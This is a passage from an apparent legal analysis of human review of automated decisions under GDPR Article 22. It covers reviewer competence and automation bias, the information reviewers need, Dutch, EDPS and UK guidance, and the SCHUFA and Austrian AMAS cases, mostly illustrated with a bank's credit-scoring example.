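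Neither the Working Party nor the Dutch authority ruled out a second signature. Under the Dutch draft, it matters how easily reviewers can go against the algorithm and whether they meet obstacles when they do, so whether a second signature is acceptable probably depends on when it is required and how managers handle requests. If the bank requires a manager's signature for every loan above €50,000, whatever the software recommends, the rule is about the size of the loan and does not favour the software. If it requires one only when the reviewer disagrees with the software, the bank should be able to show that managers answer before the letter goes out and approve well-founded overrides. If a manager is never available, or sends every request back with more questions, the reviewer can do little more than comment, like Marta.

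### A reviewer who has never overridden the software

A reviewer may have permission to override the software, a working button for doing so and enough time, yet agree with the software in every case for a year. She may still have taken a real part in every decision, like the loan officer who read forty files closely and agreed each time. On this view, she has authority whether or not she uses it, just as a judge who has never acquitted anyone still has the power to acquit.

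The contrary argument is that a year without overrides looks like the fabricated involvement that the Working Party ruled out. The Dutch authority's wording helps reconcile the two positions. The authority expects reviewers to override "when necessary", so a year without overrides counts against the bank only if an override was necessary.

An inspector cannot tell from the number of overrides alone whether a reviewer has the power to change the outcome. About half of the Polish counsellors had never changed a profile, although all of them had the option on their screens. Some may never have come across a clear mistake, while others may have been afraid of the ministry, short of time or content to adjust the answers instead. An inspector would learn more by asking the reviewer to demonstrate an override and finding out what happened to colleagues who made one. The inspector could also check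 the files the reviewer confirmed for obvious errors, such as a debt recorded under a different date of birth. If she noticed such an error and confirmed the refusal anyway, she probably did not feel free to use her authority. If she missed it, the problem is more likely to be her competence, her workload or the information the bank showed her.

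## Competence: knowledge of the decision and of the system

A loan officer who is free to reverse a refusal may still confirm it because they did not notice that it was based on someone else's debt. The Article 29 Working Party wanted reviewers to have the "competence" to change a decision, but it did not explain what they need to know. Competence could mean skill in the subject, an understanding of how the system reaches its output, or the ability to recognise when that output is wrong.

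Competence most naturally means skill in the subject of the decision. To change a refusal, a loan officer has to judge for herself whether the applicant can repay, so she must know about lending. She could have learned this without ever working with a scoring system.

A skilled lender can still misuse a score she doesn't understand. Suppose an applicant's score is only 480 because of an unpaid debt. If the lender treats the score and the debt as separate reasons to refuse the loan, she counts the debt twice. The statistician who developed the model would not make this mistake, but might not know that a builder's income often drops in winter.

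To recognise errors, a reviewer needs some knowledge of both the decision and the system, as well as attention and a willingness to doubt the system. A reviewer could pass exams on lending and on the scoring model, yet still confirm a wrong refusal because the score looks authoritative. The ability to spot errors benefits applicants most directly, but a training certificate is poor evidence of it.

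### What the Dutch guidance expects reviewers to know

In its 2025 draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explicitly stated that reviewers need the knowledge and skills to make the decision, and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm arrives at its results. The authority reasoned that without this understanding, a reviewer would essentially have to redo the whole process to know how much weight to give the output. The ability to recognise errors appears later, in the draft's list of training topics. Organisations should ask whether reviewers can tell when an output is probably wrong, and whether they know how often the algorithm makes mistakes.

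Another question in the draft is whether reviewers have a basic knowledge of statistics. To see why this matters, suppose 20 of a bank's 1,000 automated refusals are wrong. A reviewer catches 14 of them, but also reverses 49 (5%) of the 980 correct refusals. Fewer than a quarter of her 63 overrides are right. If she knows that errors are rare, she is more likely to look for specific evidence, such as a mismatched date of birth, before she overrides the software. The authority wanted training to cover this excessive distrust, which it called "algorithmic aversion", as well as automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily.

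How well a reviewer can understand a system depends partly on the type of algorithm. A rule-based system follows steps that people wrote, so a loan officer can trace why it refused an application. In machine learning, the computer learns from data how inputs relate to the output, and even experts may struggle to explain a particular result. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thought meaningful review was generally easier to organise for rule-based systems, but did not rule it out for machine learning.

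The draft's standard of "general understanding" does not require a loan officer to calculate the score herself. It suggests testing reviewers with questions such as which inputs matter most and how changing certain variables affects the output. Joris, the untrained reviewer in the earlier example, would have failed such a test because he didn't know that one debt could lower an applicant's score by 90 points.

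The list of training topics extends beyond the algorithm to the social skills the decision requires, when to ask the data subject for more information, and how such a request might affect that person. Reviewers should know which groups the algorithm may flag more often. They should be able to justify both accepting and rejecting an output, whereas Polish counsellors had to give reasons only when they disagreed with the software. The authority warned trainers not to present the algorithm as infallible or to encourage reviewers to adjust decisions to suit the organisation's interests, such as keeping customers.

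One respondent to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consultation wanted organisations to train managers too. The EDPS included a refresher for top management in its checklist and pointed out that a change in a system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. If a bank updates its credit model every few months, its loan officers may soon be relying on training for a model it no longer uses.

Training can also affect how a regulator or court classifies a decision. *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), a summary of decisions by courts and data protection authorities, lists effective staff training among the things they examine, including training on what to consider beyond the algorithm's recommendation. An Austrian court has required controllers to instruct staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

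### Competence shared by a team

One person may not be able to learn everything the draft expects. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that evaluating an algorithm can be more complex than making the decision, and that some decisions, such as those in medicine, already require highly specialised knowledge. For such cases it suggested a team-in-the-loop, which combines the people who decide about data subjects with colleagues who know how to evaluate the algorithm.

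This is a sensible reading of the 2018 guidelines, because the applicant needs a competent decision and has little reason to care whether the competence comes from one employee or two. But the knowledge has to reach the person who decides before the decision takes effect. If a bank's statistician checks the scoring model once a year and never speaks to the loan officers, the bank has the necessary knowledge, but it doesn't help an officer faced with a puzzling score.

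A shared review works better if the officer can call the statistician about a particular file and the bank holds the letter until she has an answer. But the officer must know enough to realise when to call. Even with the statistician's number, Joris could still have confirmed the refusal, because nothing about the score seemed strange to him. A team can reduce how much each reviewer needs to know, but everyone who handles files alone still needs some understanding of the system.

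### The Portuguese decision on exam-monitoring software

In 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority, the Comissão Nacional de Proteção de Dados, assessed software that a university planned to use for monitoring remote exams. The software analysed students' behaviour and flagged possible cheating, and a member of staff could then step in. *From data subjects to data suspects* (Giannopoulou, Ducato, Angiolini and colleagues, 2023) compares the decision with others on similar software.

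The authority doubted that the staff's role amounted to genuine human intervention. Teachers had no clear instructions from the university and no transparent information about the parameters the algorithm used to identify deviant behaviour, so they had little basis for drawing their own conclusions. For example, if the software gives a student a high score for often looking away from the screen, a teacher who doesn't know why the score is high cannot easily judge whether the student was reading hidden notes or just thinking.

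The authority objected that the missing instructions left the teachers too much discretion over the use of the software, which could lead the university to collect more data than it needed. The teachers had not been told enough to use that discretion well. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on common mistakes in designing human review, describes a similar problem in the Basque Country, where judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts severe violence by a partner, and in some cases followed its recommendations uncritically.

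The Portuguese decision is a weaker precedent than it first appears. The authority expressed doubt about human intervention but did not examine whether an exception in Article 22 applied, though it alluded to students' lack of remedies. It ordered the software provider to destroy the collected data because of breaches of other GDPR principles, including purpose limitation and data minimisation. In the same year, the Italian authority examined a similar tool and concluded that it was not fully automated, so Article 22 did not apply. The Portuguese approach is closer to the 2018 guidelines because the authority considered whether the teachers could assess what the software flagged.

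The risk that students will get around the parameters does not justify leaving the reviewers uninformed, because a university can explain the parameters to its teachers in confidence. In another exam-monitoring case reported by Giannopoulou and colleagues, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that full disclosure to students could conflict with effective fraud prevention.

### Whether skilled reviewers catch errors

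Records of real decisions rarely show how good reviewers are at catching errors, because often nobody knows which outputs were wrong. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. The officers may have trusted the system blindly, or its recommendations may usually have been right. Researchers can separate these explanations in experiments by comparing how people perform with correct and incorrect recommendations.

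In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. All of them were qualified to read mammograms without help, but this skill did not reliably protect them from wrong suggestions.

In a 2021 experiment described in the same EDPS paper, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients presented in short case histories. Some histories came with a recommendation from a machine-learning system and various forms of explanation. The clinicians chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation can evidently make a bad recommendation more convincing, so reviewers may not spot errors just because they can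 see the system's reasons.

Neither experiment directly tested a bank's loan officers. The participants worked on test cases, and medical images differ from credit files. A more recent study is closer to the loan example. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on human resources and lending decisions. Some participants received AI recommendations and others did not. One of the two AI systems was designed to reduce bias. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

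That result concerns discrimination, which is harder to spot than a mistaken debt. A loan officer who sees one refused applicant at a time may find nothing wrong with any of the files, even if the software refuses women more often than men with the same finances. The pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions. So even a very competent reviewer of individual cases is a weak safeguard against a biased system unless the controller also assigns someone to check the overall results.

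Seeing an algorithm's risk score can also make people more likely to judge something a risk, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's summary of an earlier experiment in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021). This could happen even if the score is accurate. A loan officer who would normally weigh an applicant's risk against the loan's value to a growing business might give the risk more weight simply because the score is on her screen.

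These experiments are mainly evidence against treating a professional qualification as proof of competence. Radiologists and clinicians have years of professional education, but that is not the same as practice in spotting a particular system's mistakes. The experiments do not show that reviewers never catch errors or that training makes no difference. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards.

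### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green argues that people cannot reliably do what oversight rules require, and that the rules make governments more willing to use flawed and controversial algorithms because a human is supposed to catch the errors. He wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks that operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task". A bank, for example, may have bought its credit model because it predicts defaults better than the loan officers do. It would be odd to expect those officers to improve its predictions by looking at the same data.

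Green's objection is weaker against a reviewer who checks the facts behind a prediction than against one who judges the prediction itself. A loan officer can notice that a debt belongs to another person without predicting defaults better than the model. She only has to know something about the applicant that the model got wrong or didn't take into account. But many reviewers have to both check the facts and judge the prediction, and the experiments suggest that a confident recommendation can mislead even experts.

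The second part of the argument, that oversight legitimises bad systems, is especially relevant to Article 22. If a bank avoids the article by adding a reviewer who misses most errors, the applicant loses the right to contest the decision and gains very little. Respondents to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consultation similarly warned that involving reviewers can legitimise a system while making it harder to hold to account.

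According to the EDPS, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases, while its providers relied on oncologists to catch mistakes. The oncologists were highly qualified, but many did not have the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently, so relying on them did not make the system suitable for patients.

The Working Party's 2018 guidelines arguably already address this problem, because a reviewer without competence does not count, so a controller cannot use one to escape Article 22. But this works only if regulators test competence properly. The radiologists in the *Radiology* study would easily pass a test based on job titles and training certificates, even though their accuracy fell when the system was wrong. Green's objection is much weaker if regulators instead check whether reviewers catch the system's errors.

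Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, were more optimistic. They agreed that human intervention does not solve everything and that automation bias limits it, but argued that the GDPR allows meaningful intervention and that authorities can enforce it. They wanted controllers to use the impact assessment to evaluate human review throughout the system's life and to show that it is meaningful. In practice this is fairly close to Green's demand for evidence, though Lazcoz and de Hert relied mainly on duties already in the GDPR.

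### Interfaces, training and planted errors

Better interfaces might help reviewers notice more mistakes. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned that a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none, and that a score of 0.5 means little without an explanation of what it is based on. It also warned about anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one sees. A loan officer who first reads "high risk" may interpret the rest of the file in that light.

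One safeguard against automation bias is to have a loan officer decide before she sees the software's score. The Dutch draft calls this "cognitive forcing" and suggests using it for some decisions, to test whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgement. The EDPS similarly suggested asking for a prior decision in tasks that are not urgent, to detect automation bias. If the officer would have approved a loan but changes her mind when she sees the score, the bank can ask her why. She may have learned something useful from the score or deferred to it. But she has to assess each of these files from scratch, which takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

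On-screen explanations are a less certain remedy. The EDPS cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, and earlier work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations sometimes made people rely more on the system. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people valued explanations most when the task was difficult and the explanation simple. In the experiment with the 220 clinicians, however, a simple explanation made wrong recommendations more harmful. A bank should therefore test an explanation with both wrong and correct scores before giving it to reviewers.

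The EDPS checklist calls for training exercises based on known failures, and for regular tests of how reviewers decide without the system. For Joris, an hour with ten old files in which the software had confused two people would probably be more useful than a general lecture on automation bias. But training on known failures may not prepare him for a new kind of mistake, and what he learns may fade after he sees hundreds of correct scores in a row.

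Organisations can keep reviewers alert by planting test cases in their work. The EDPS describes an example from airport security, Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposed a similar method called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether reviewers disagree with them.

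Planting errors in test cases is the most direct way to answer Green, because it measures the ability that the experiments put in doubt. A bank could create fictional applicants, give some of them a debt record with the wrong date of birth, and see whether its loan officers confirm the resulting refusals. It should also include correct refusals, because otherwise an officer who overrides everything would get a perfect score. The test also has to be large enough to estimate an officer's detection rate precisely. If an officer catches 28 of 40 planted errors, her measured rate is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

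The choice of errors also matters, since a bank can easily get a good result by planting only obvious ones. To test for the kind of bias that Gaudeul and colleagues studied, it could give different officers files that are identical except for the applicant's sex and compare their decisions. Under the EDPS checklist, such tests should not affect real people or make operators perform worse. Officers who expect punishment for every missed error may start rejecting good outputs to be safe.

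Neither the 2018 guidelines nor the Dutch draft sets a pass mark. Catching nine out of ten planted errors is good evidence that a bank's officers are competent, but officers who catch only one in ten are hardly a meaningful check on the software. For results in between, a regulator would have to consider how serious the missed errors are and whether the bank did anything about them. If officers still miss most errors after better training and a clearer screen, the bank should stop relying on their review to keep its decisions outside Article 22.

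## Information: considering all the relevant data

A reviewer can spot an error only if she can see the facts that reveal it. Ines, the experienced loan officer in the earlier example, confirmed a wrong refusal because the payment history was in a system she could not open. The 2018 guidelines address this problem in one sentence, which says that reviewers should consider "all the relevant data". That could mean anything from just the number on the screen to facts that nobody at the bank knows yet.

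### Four readings of the phrase

Suppose the software calculated the applicant's score of 480 from income, total debts and missed payments. The credit agency's record of the old debt also contains a date of birth, which the software did not use.

| What the loan officer considers | In this case | Can she discover the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The system's output | The score and the recommendation to refuse | No |
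| The inputs the system used | Income, total debts, missed payments | Only if a figure looks implausible |
| The whole file | The agency's full record and any letters | Yes, if she compares the dates of birth |
| Facts outside the file | The applicant's statement that the debt belongs to someone else | Yes, even if the dates of birth match |

A human reviewer needs more than the system's output. A loan officer who sees only a score of 480 has nothing to compare it with, so she can only apply it or guess. This is almost exactly the situation in the Article 29 Working Party's example of fabricated involvement. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens contrasted an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker", and so reaches the conclusion before a person is involved, with one that supplies several pieces of data from which a person draws a conclusion.

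The Working Party replaced the draft's "input and output data" with "relevant data", which suggests that a reviewer should look beyond the inputs. A bank could argue that the change only spared reviewers the inputs that don't matter, but the Working Party could have done that by adding "relevant" to the original phrase. For reviews after a decision, it also counted the applicant's own information among the relevant data, and it is hard to see why an applicant's explanation would be relevant after a refusal but not before it. The bank need not invite comments before every decision, but it has no reason to ignore a letter from the applicant that is already in the file.

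The guidelines require something closer to the whole file, though the word "relevant" limits this. A loan officer doesn't have to read ten years of marketing preferences, but she can't tell whether a document matters unless she can open it. The most workable reading is that she should have access to anything in the file that might affect the decision, and should consider whatever does. Ines's bank did not meet the access requirement.

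A reviewer has only a limited duty to consider facts outside the file. She cannot consider what nobody has told her, and requiring her to investigate every applicant's life would be unworkable and intrusive. But when the file shows that something is missing, such as an explanation for a six-month gap in income, she needs some way to find out more.

The guidelines' example of a human who "takes account of other factors" supports a broad reading, but the Working Party didn't say what it meant by "other". It could mean factors other than the system's recommendation, in which case looking again at the applicant's income would be enough. It could also mean factors other than the data behind the recommendation, in which case the reviewer would need new information. The Working Party gave the example only to show one kind of decision that is not solely automated, so a decision is not necessarily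 solely automated when the reviewer finds no other factors to consider.

### The Dutch guidance on relevant factors

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' 2025 draft gave reviewers a say in what information is relevant. A reviewer may conclude that the algorithm's data are sufficient or that she needs something else. If she is not free to make that judgement, the decision may still count as solely automated. The authority encouraged controllers to list the relevant factors in advance with their reviewers, but did not want the list to be exhaustive.

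The authority bases this on a division of labour taken from a 2020 article by Reuben Binns, in which algorithms reflect general patterns and humans consider the circumstances of the individual case. Three of the authority's examples show that the information a reviewer needs can come from different sources.

In one example, an algorithm treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud, but someone has only misplaced a comma, typing 1255,0 instead of 125,50 and making the amount ten times too large. A reviewer can recognise the typo from the same figure the algorithm used.

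In another example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. The reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist appointment that day. The appointment isn't in the clock data, but the employer may well have it in a calendar.

The last example concerns people whose home address is protected, perhaps because someone has threatened them. Their address field is empty, which may cause an algorithm to produce a wrong result. The file may not explain why the field is empty, so the reviewer may have to contact the person. A reviewer restricted to the algorithm's inputs would probably catch the comma error, miss the dentist appointment, and might make the same mistake as the algorithm about the empty field.

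A reviewer who notices a mistake in the data also needs a way to correct it. The authority suggested that organisations ask whether reviewers can disregard, complement or correct the algorithm's data, and respondents to its consultation also wanted reviewers to be able to delete data. If a loan officer can remove the mistaken debt, the software recalculates the score as 570 and the bank approves the loan. Otherwise, she has to approve it despite a score that is still 480, and the same debt will count against the applicant next time.

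Applicants can have errors in their data corrected, and they can also add information to it. The Working Party gave the example of a doctor's surgery whose computer places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The classification may be statistically correct even if the patient never becomes ill, but the patient can add a statement, for instance one based on more detailed examinations elsewhere. A reviewer would find it hard to dismiss a similar statement in a loan file as irrelevant. Few applicants will add one before a refusal, because they don't yet know what the bank has on file.

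The Dutch authority recognised that more information may not always improve a decision, because reviewers have biases and some factors suit an algorithm better. An algorithm is better suited to checking whether a job applicant has the required years of experience, for example, while judging the quality of a cover letter generally needs a human. In another of its examples, a delivery company's algorithm selects complaints by the customer's rating, and an employee then judges whether each complaint is specific and serious enough to pursue. A vague complaint might be an attempt to harass the delivery person, which the rating would not show.

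### Models that no person can read

Some algorithms use hundreds or thousands of data points. If a credit model has 2,000 inputs and a loan officer spends one second on each, she needs 33 minutes per applicant. If she has four minutes per file, she can check only 240 inputs, or 12%. She would also learn little from checking them, because in a complex model the effect of one input can depend on many others.

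The word "relevant" allows the bank to show her fewer inputs, but then someone has to choose them. An obvious choice is the ten inputs that affected the score most. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, guidance from the UK regulator, describes tools that identify such inputs by building a simpler model around a single result. These tools can help reveal errors, but they do not reproduce the real system's logic and can mislead, especially when that system has very many inputs.

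An accurate list of the ten largest effects on a score may still leave out a mistake that changes the decision. Suppose an applicant scores 517, three points below the bank's limit, and an incorrect address history has lowered the score by five points. With the correct history, the score would be 522 and the bank would lend, but a five-point effect may be too small to make the list. A bank that shortens the list should therefore show more detail for applicants close to the limit.

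A short list of figures can also look complete to a reviewer. Respondents to the Dutch consultation pointed out that people concentrate on the information in front of them and ignore what they don't know, which leads to hasty conclusions. The respondents wanted organisations to explain to reviewers why they had chosen those data and presented them that way. A bank could go further and list what it has left out, so that a loan officer knows, for instance, that nobody has compared the dates of birth.

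The ICO warned that reviewers who cannot assess a model's output may start agreeing with it automatically, which makes the decisions in effect solely automated. Some Dutch respondents went further and thought that nobody can meaningfully review an unexplainable model.

A loan officer can sometimes review a decision usefully without understanding all 2,000 inputs. The ICO noted that machine-learning systems are prone to errors about people whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the training data. For example, an applicant who has just returned from ten years abroad may have almost no credit history. The officer can see from the application form that the applicant's situation is unusual, ask for foreign bank statements, and give the score less weight.

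If the reviewer can neither interpret the score nor judge the application from other documents, the model's complexity should not excuse the bank. The Working Party wrote that complexity is "no excuse" for a controller's failure to inform data subjects. It did not repeat the point for reviewers, but the same reasoning applies, since the bank chose the model and could have chosen one with fewer and clearer inputs.

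### Data minimisation and sensitive data

Considering all the relevant data seems to conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for their purpose. Each extra document a reviewer reads reveals more about the applicant to a stranger. The ICO acknowledged this trade-off, noting that human review can further erode privacy if reviewers need additional personal data to check an output.

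Data minimisation allows a controller to use relevant data that the decision requires, and the word "adequate" means that a controller can also have too little. Ines's bank could hardly use the principle to justify hiding the payment history from her. It had already collected the history and used it to calculate the score, so showing it to her would only add one authorised reader.

The principle matters more when a reviewer wants new information. A bank that demanded six months of statements from every applicant, in case a reviewer might need them, would probably collect far more than necessary. Asking one applicant about one unexplained debt is much easier to justify. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens added that people may experience such a request negatively, and that further investigation can itself affect them significantly. For example, if a loan officer phones an applicant's employer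 to confirm a salary, the employer learns that the applicant wants to borrow money, which the officer could have avoided by asking the applicant for a payslip.

Often the reviewer needs only part of a fact. In the warehouse example, a dentist appointment arguably counts as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A calendar entry reading "approved absence until 10:00" would explain the late arrival just as well without revealing the appointment. Similarly, a reviewer who sees an empty address field needs to know only that the address is protected.

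That solution doesn't work when the sensitive fact is itself the explanation. For example, an applicant may have missed three payments while in hospital. The hospital stay is relevant because it suggests that the missed payments are a poor guide to the applicant's future reliability, but the bank needs a specific legal ground to use health data, such as the applicant's explicit consent. The bank can let applicants explain missed payments and decide for themselves whether to mention their health. Some will prefer not to, and the reviewer must then decide without a fact that would have helped. The guidelines do not treat this as a failure of review, which makes sense because the applicant chose to keep the fact private.

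Under Article 22(4), a solely automated decision that uses sensitive data needs one of the usual three exceptions and, in addition, either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Suppose an insurer uses health data to price policies and relies on its reviewers to stay outside Article 22. If a regulator finds that the reviewers lacked the relevant data, the contract exception alone is not enough, and the insurer must also have explicit consent or a law that meets this test.

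### Amount, context and order

The way a screen presents data can change what a reviewer considers, even when the data are the same. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compared data without context to an oxygen meter in an office, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the level should be. Likewise, a loan officer can't interpret a score of 480 without knowing that the limit is 520 and how applicants usually score.

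One of the authority's examples is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft in 1988. The ship's display did not make the aircraft's movement clear, so the crew had to compare figures and do calculations in their heads or on scrap paper. They had much of the data they needed, but not in a form they could use quickly. A loan officer under time pressure faces a milder version of this problem if she has to add up debts from four screens.

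The order in which a reviewer sees the information matters because of anchoring. If she sees the label "potential fraudster" before the rest of a complete file, she has formally considered all the relevant data, but the label has influenced how she interpreted the rest. The bank can reduce this effect without making her decide every case twice. Even two minutes with the documents before the score appears would give her a chance to form her own impression.

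A precise number can outweigh a reviewer's own impression. The Dutch draft describes an interviewer who thinks a job candidate lacks leadership qualities and then learns that an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer may start to doubt their own judgement because it is harder to explain than a number. The interview may still be the better evidence, since it shows how the candidate responds to questions, which a cover letter does not.

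The order of the files can also affect who gets investigated. If an office sorts 300 flagged people alphabetically by town and has time to investigate only 100, someone from Amsterdam is more likely to be investigated than someone from Zoetermeer. A random order would avoid this. The authority also suggested mixing in some people the algorithm had not selected, so that the reviewer can no longer infer that something is wrong with a file from its being in the pile.

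Another suggestion was to replace a general risk score with a description of the particular risk, such as theft or vandalism, which requires more thought from the reviewer. The authority warned that changing how information is presented can change the decision. If a bank shows some loan officers a score and others a written description, two applicants with the same finances may get different answers. The bank should therefore test a new display before using it on real applicants.

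The 2018 guidelines do not mention how information is presented to the reviewer, and a regulator would struggle to classify a decision as solely automated just because the score was at the top of the screen. Presentation is more likely to decide a case that is already doubtful, such as one where the reviewer also has very little time.

### A reviewer with only the system's data

It is unclear whether a reviewer who sees only the data the system used can ever satisfy the criterion. The ICO leaned towards saying they cannot, because such a reviewer is "arguably" not taking other factors into account, so the decision may count as solely automated. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final Dutch guidance also expects reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

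A practical argument for this position is that a loan officer who sees only the three numbers the software used to calculate a score can do little except repeat the calculation, probably less accurately. If one of the numbers is wrong, she will be working from the same wrong number.

However, the guidelines call for all the relevant data, which need not be more than the system had. If the system used everything relevant, a reviewer with the same data has everything she needs, and data minimisation counts against giving her more. An older page, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, states that a process is not solely automated if someone "weighs up and interprets" the result before applying it, which does not obviously require any new facts. Both ICO pages have limited weight in the EU, and the regulator has been revising its guidance on automated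 decisions since UK law changed in 2025, as ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains.

People can also notice things that software overlooks in the same data. Suppose a speed camera system issues fines based on a photograph, a number plate and a speed. An officer looking at the same photograph may see that the vehicle is an ambulance with its lights on, or that the software misread a muddy plate. A model may use age only in bands such as 20–39, while a reviewer reading the application form can see that the applicant is 39 and might be better grouped with slightly older people.

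The second position is more convincing when the reviewer has photographs, letters or other rich material, and the first when she has only a handful of numbers. But even the officer with the photograph may be reviewing a driver who was rushing a passenger to hospital in a private car, which no photograph would show. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggested asking whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. The second question is probably more important. A reviewer who can request further information, and finds in most cases that she doesn't need it, can reasonably claim to have considered all the relevant data. If she can't request it, the controller has to show that nothing outside the system's data could have mattered, which will be difficult for a decision that depends as much on personal circumstances as a loan does.

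## When a score decides the outcome in practice

Suppose a loan officer can approve any application, understands the scoring system and has the whole file. In a year she reviews 200 applicants who score below the bank's limit, and she refuses 194 of them. She formally meets every criterion in the 2018 guidelines, but the applicants may suspect that the score determined the outcome.

The Court of Justice considered a similar situation in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). It examined how much weight the lender gave the score, not the qualities of the person who used it. National courts and governments have since had to work out how this fits with the older criteria.

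### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates credit scores and supplies them to businesses such as banks. It assigns a person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice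 whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, which reproduces the judgment, companies had generally assumed that a credit decision fell outside Article 22 if a human took the last step, even if that person relied heavily on a score.

Article 22 has three conditions: a decision, solely automated processing and serious effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's software produced that result automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. It concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding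 whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The Court thus placed the decision earlier in the process than SCHUFA had. If the score is the decision, a bank employee who looks at it afterwards cannot stop it from being solely automated. The employee's behaviour matters only as evidence of how strongly the score affects the applicant.

The Court ruled this way mainly to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR guarantees for automated decisions. The bank could not give it to her either, because a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. Article 22's limits on when automated decisions are allowed would also not apply to the score, despite its effect on her.

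Producing such a score is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

### What the Court left open about reviewers

The judgment sets no test for a human reviewer. Noguera writes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan, but the Court did not discuss such an employee. It did not ask whether anyone at the bank could override the score, knew how to interpret it or had access to other information about OQ. It mentioned human intervention only as a safeguard for people who have already received an automated decision.

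The Court also gave no figure for "draws strongly". Its finding about "almost all cases" concerned only applicants with low scores. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank and 200 score too low. The bank refuses 194 of those 200, and 160 of the other 800 for reasons such as unstable income. Its decisions match the score in 834 cases, or 83%, which suggests a fair amount of independent judgement. But it refuses 97% of the applicants with low scores. On the Court's reasoning, the 97% figure matters more, and a bank that reported only the 83% would give a misleading picture.

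Even the 97% figure does not show whether the officers read the files or simply apply the limit. The Court did not need to find out, because OQ lacked an explanation of her score either way.

The effect of SCHUFA is less clear when a bank calculates its own scores. The bank has the information the applicant needs, and a regulator can hold it directly responsible for the refusal, so the Court's concern about a gap between two companies does not arise. A bank could therefore argue that SCHUFA is irrelevant and that only the quality of its reviewers matters. A similar argument was tested in an Austrian case about jobseekers.

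### The Austrian algorithm and the 2020 ban

Austria's public employment service began developing a system for estimating people's chances of finding work in 2016. The system, known as AMAS, calculated the probability that a jobseeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's supreme administrative court, listed ten inputs in its judgment on the case:

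- age group, gender, nationality group and education
- health impairments and care responsibilities
- occupational group and previous career
- the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered with the service

The software then grouped people by whether their chances were high, medium or low. The service intended to give the most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. People in the low group would still have had access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialist training, as PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports.

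An adviser had the final say over the jobseeker's group. Under the service's internal rules, the adviser had to discuss the jobseeker's career, wishes and reasons for being unemployed, and use the score as a starting point. If the jobseeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record the disagreement. Advisers could also learn things in the interview that AMAS did not use, such as motivation, addiction, debts or housing problems.

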